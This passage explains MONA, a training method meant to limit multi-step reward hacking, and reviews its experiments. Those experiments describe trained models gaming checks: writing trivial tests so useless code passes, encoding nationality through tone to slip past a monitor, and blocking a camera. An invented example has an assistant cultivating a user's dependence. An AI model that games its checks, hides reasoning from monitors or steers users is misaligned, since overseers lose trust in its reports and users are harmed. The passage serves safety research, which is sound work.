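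The time horizon a judge considers can differ from the one the algorithm optimizes over. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to limit *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. In its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer looks far ahead when judging a step, but training rewards the step only for that judgment and for its immediate result.

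Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action that maximizes

reward now + expected later rewards

where later rewards may count for less. MONA replaces the second term:

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes it without seeing what the action actually led to. In an invented example, the reward is Ruth's own rating of how things are going:

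| Assistant's first reply | Rating now | Later ratings | Overseer's approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests asking Tess what happened | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Suggests bringing such worries to the assistant instead of friends | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The second reply is rewarded under ordinary training because Ruth later has nobody else to compare the assistant with. Under MONA, her later ratings don't affect the reward for the first reply. The overseer only has to see no good reason for the strategy's first step, and doesn't have to detect the whole strategy.

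Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, then wrote code and earned a reward for each test the code passed. An AI grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to repeat one trivial test. For a problem about sorting lists, all ten of its tests used the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

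In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers constructed the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most

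0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA-trained model scored about 0.4, and the ordinarily trained model scored higher. A monitor almost never found any mention of nationality in the ordinarily trained model's summaries, but that model had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and then to infer the decision from the tone. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in the application, its performance dropped sharply, while the MONA-trained model's did not change.

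This test is weaker evidence about the overseer's role than it first appears. When the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality, the results stayed much the same. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The results probably depended mostly on the short optimization span and little on the quality of the approval.

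The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and score with both. An agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by accurate approval, pushed in a single box. Agents that optimized over more steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over somewhat more steps to solve the task, but with the right number it could still do so without blocking the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used the published code to reproduce the contrast between MONA and ordinary training.

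### What MONA gives up

An overseer can't approve of a good plan without seeing why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning such a move. But MONA would also give it no incentive to learn a harmful strategy that people can't follow.

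How much is lost depends on how good the forecasts are. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval perfectly forecasts the results of optimal behavior, training on it would produce optimal behavior. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each point on, the trained system does at least as well as the expert and can do better. Success in these proofs means earning the specified reward, so they don't show that the behavior is what people want.

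MONA doesn't prevent *single-step* reward hacking, in which one action earns a reward it doesn't deserve. If an overseer likes flattery, MONA will train the assistant to flatter. The assistant also still has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well. The researchers therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They recommended MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't follow, but not for the systems of early 2025, where they expected developers to catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

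Developers can also choose a span between one step and the whole task. The system then optimizes the rewards of the next few steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. A longer span generally makes the system more capable but gives it more room for strategies the overseer doesn't understand. For Ruth's assistant, the span might cover a single conversation rather than all four. A clarifying question could then get credit for the better advice that followed. If the assistant made Ruth more dependent on it by the third week, it would get no reward for that beyond the overseer's approval at the time.

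### Can foresight be both the problem and the solution?

Liang and colleagues want raters to judge after the outcome because an assistant can manipulate the raters' forecasts, while Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to judge beforehand because an assistant can manipulate outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues discuss the earlier work and argue that hindsight addresses sycophancy, a single-step problem, but leaves systems open to multi-step reward hacking.

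They also support this with an experiment on the loan task, which kept the short optimization span but based approval on an outcome. A fixed copy of the original model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the summary earned approval if the decision was correct. The model being trained soon learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries again, because the fixed copy responded to the tone. An assistant rewarded for what a simulated user does next could likewise learn wording that steers the user, whether or not the advice is sound.

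The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they involve forecasters with different information. The simulated customer in the shopping task predicted badly because it knew only what the assistant had said about the television. An overseer with the product table could reject the false claim about 8K resolution before any purchase.

Some information doesn't exist yet when the assistant replies. An overseer who reads Ruth's first conversation can see that the assistant hasn't asked about Tess's side, but can only predict how Tess will react. Experts' forecasts about friendships may be poor, and to find out, someone has to compare them with real outcomes at some point. MONA by itself offers no way to do this, because the overseer's approval must not depend on what the action led to.

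A developer could do this outside the training loop. Trials of a few hundred people per group could show which kinds of advice tend to leave users worse off, and overseers could use the results when they judge new replies. They would still judge each reply before anyone knew its outcome. The assistant would benefit from evidence about earlier users' outcomes, but it couldn't earn a reward by changing Ruth's answer to a later survey.

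This arrangement reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. Each time the developer updates the forecasts with outcomes from the latest assistant, any influence that assistant had on its users' answers enters the next round of approval. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* describes the extreme case, in which approval depends so much on outcomes that it recreates ordinary reinforcement learning. Updating less often would slow this down, as would using measures the assistant can't easily influence, such as whether Ruth and Tess have met, or Tess's own account if she agrees to give one.
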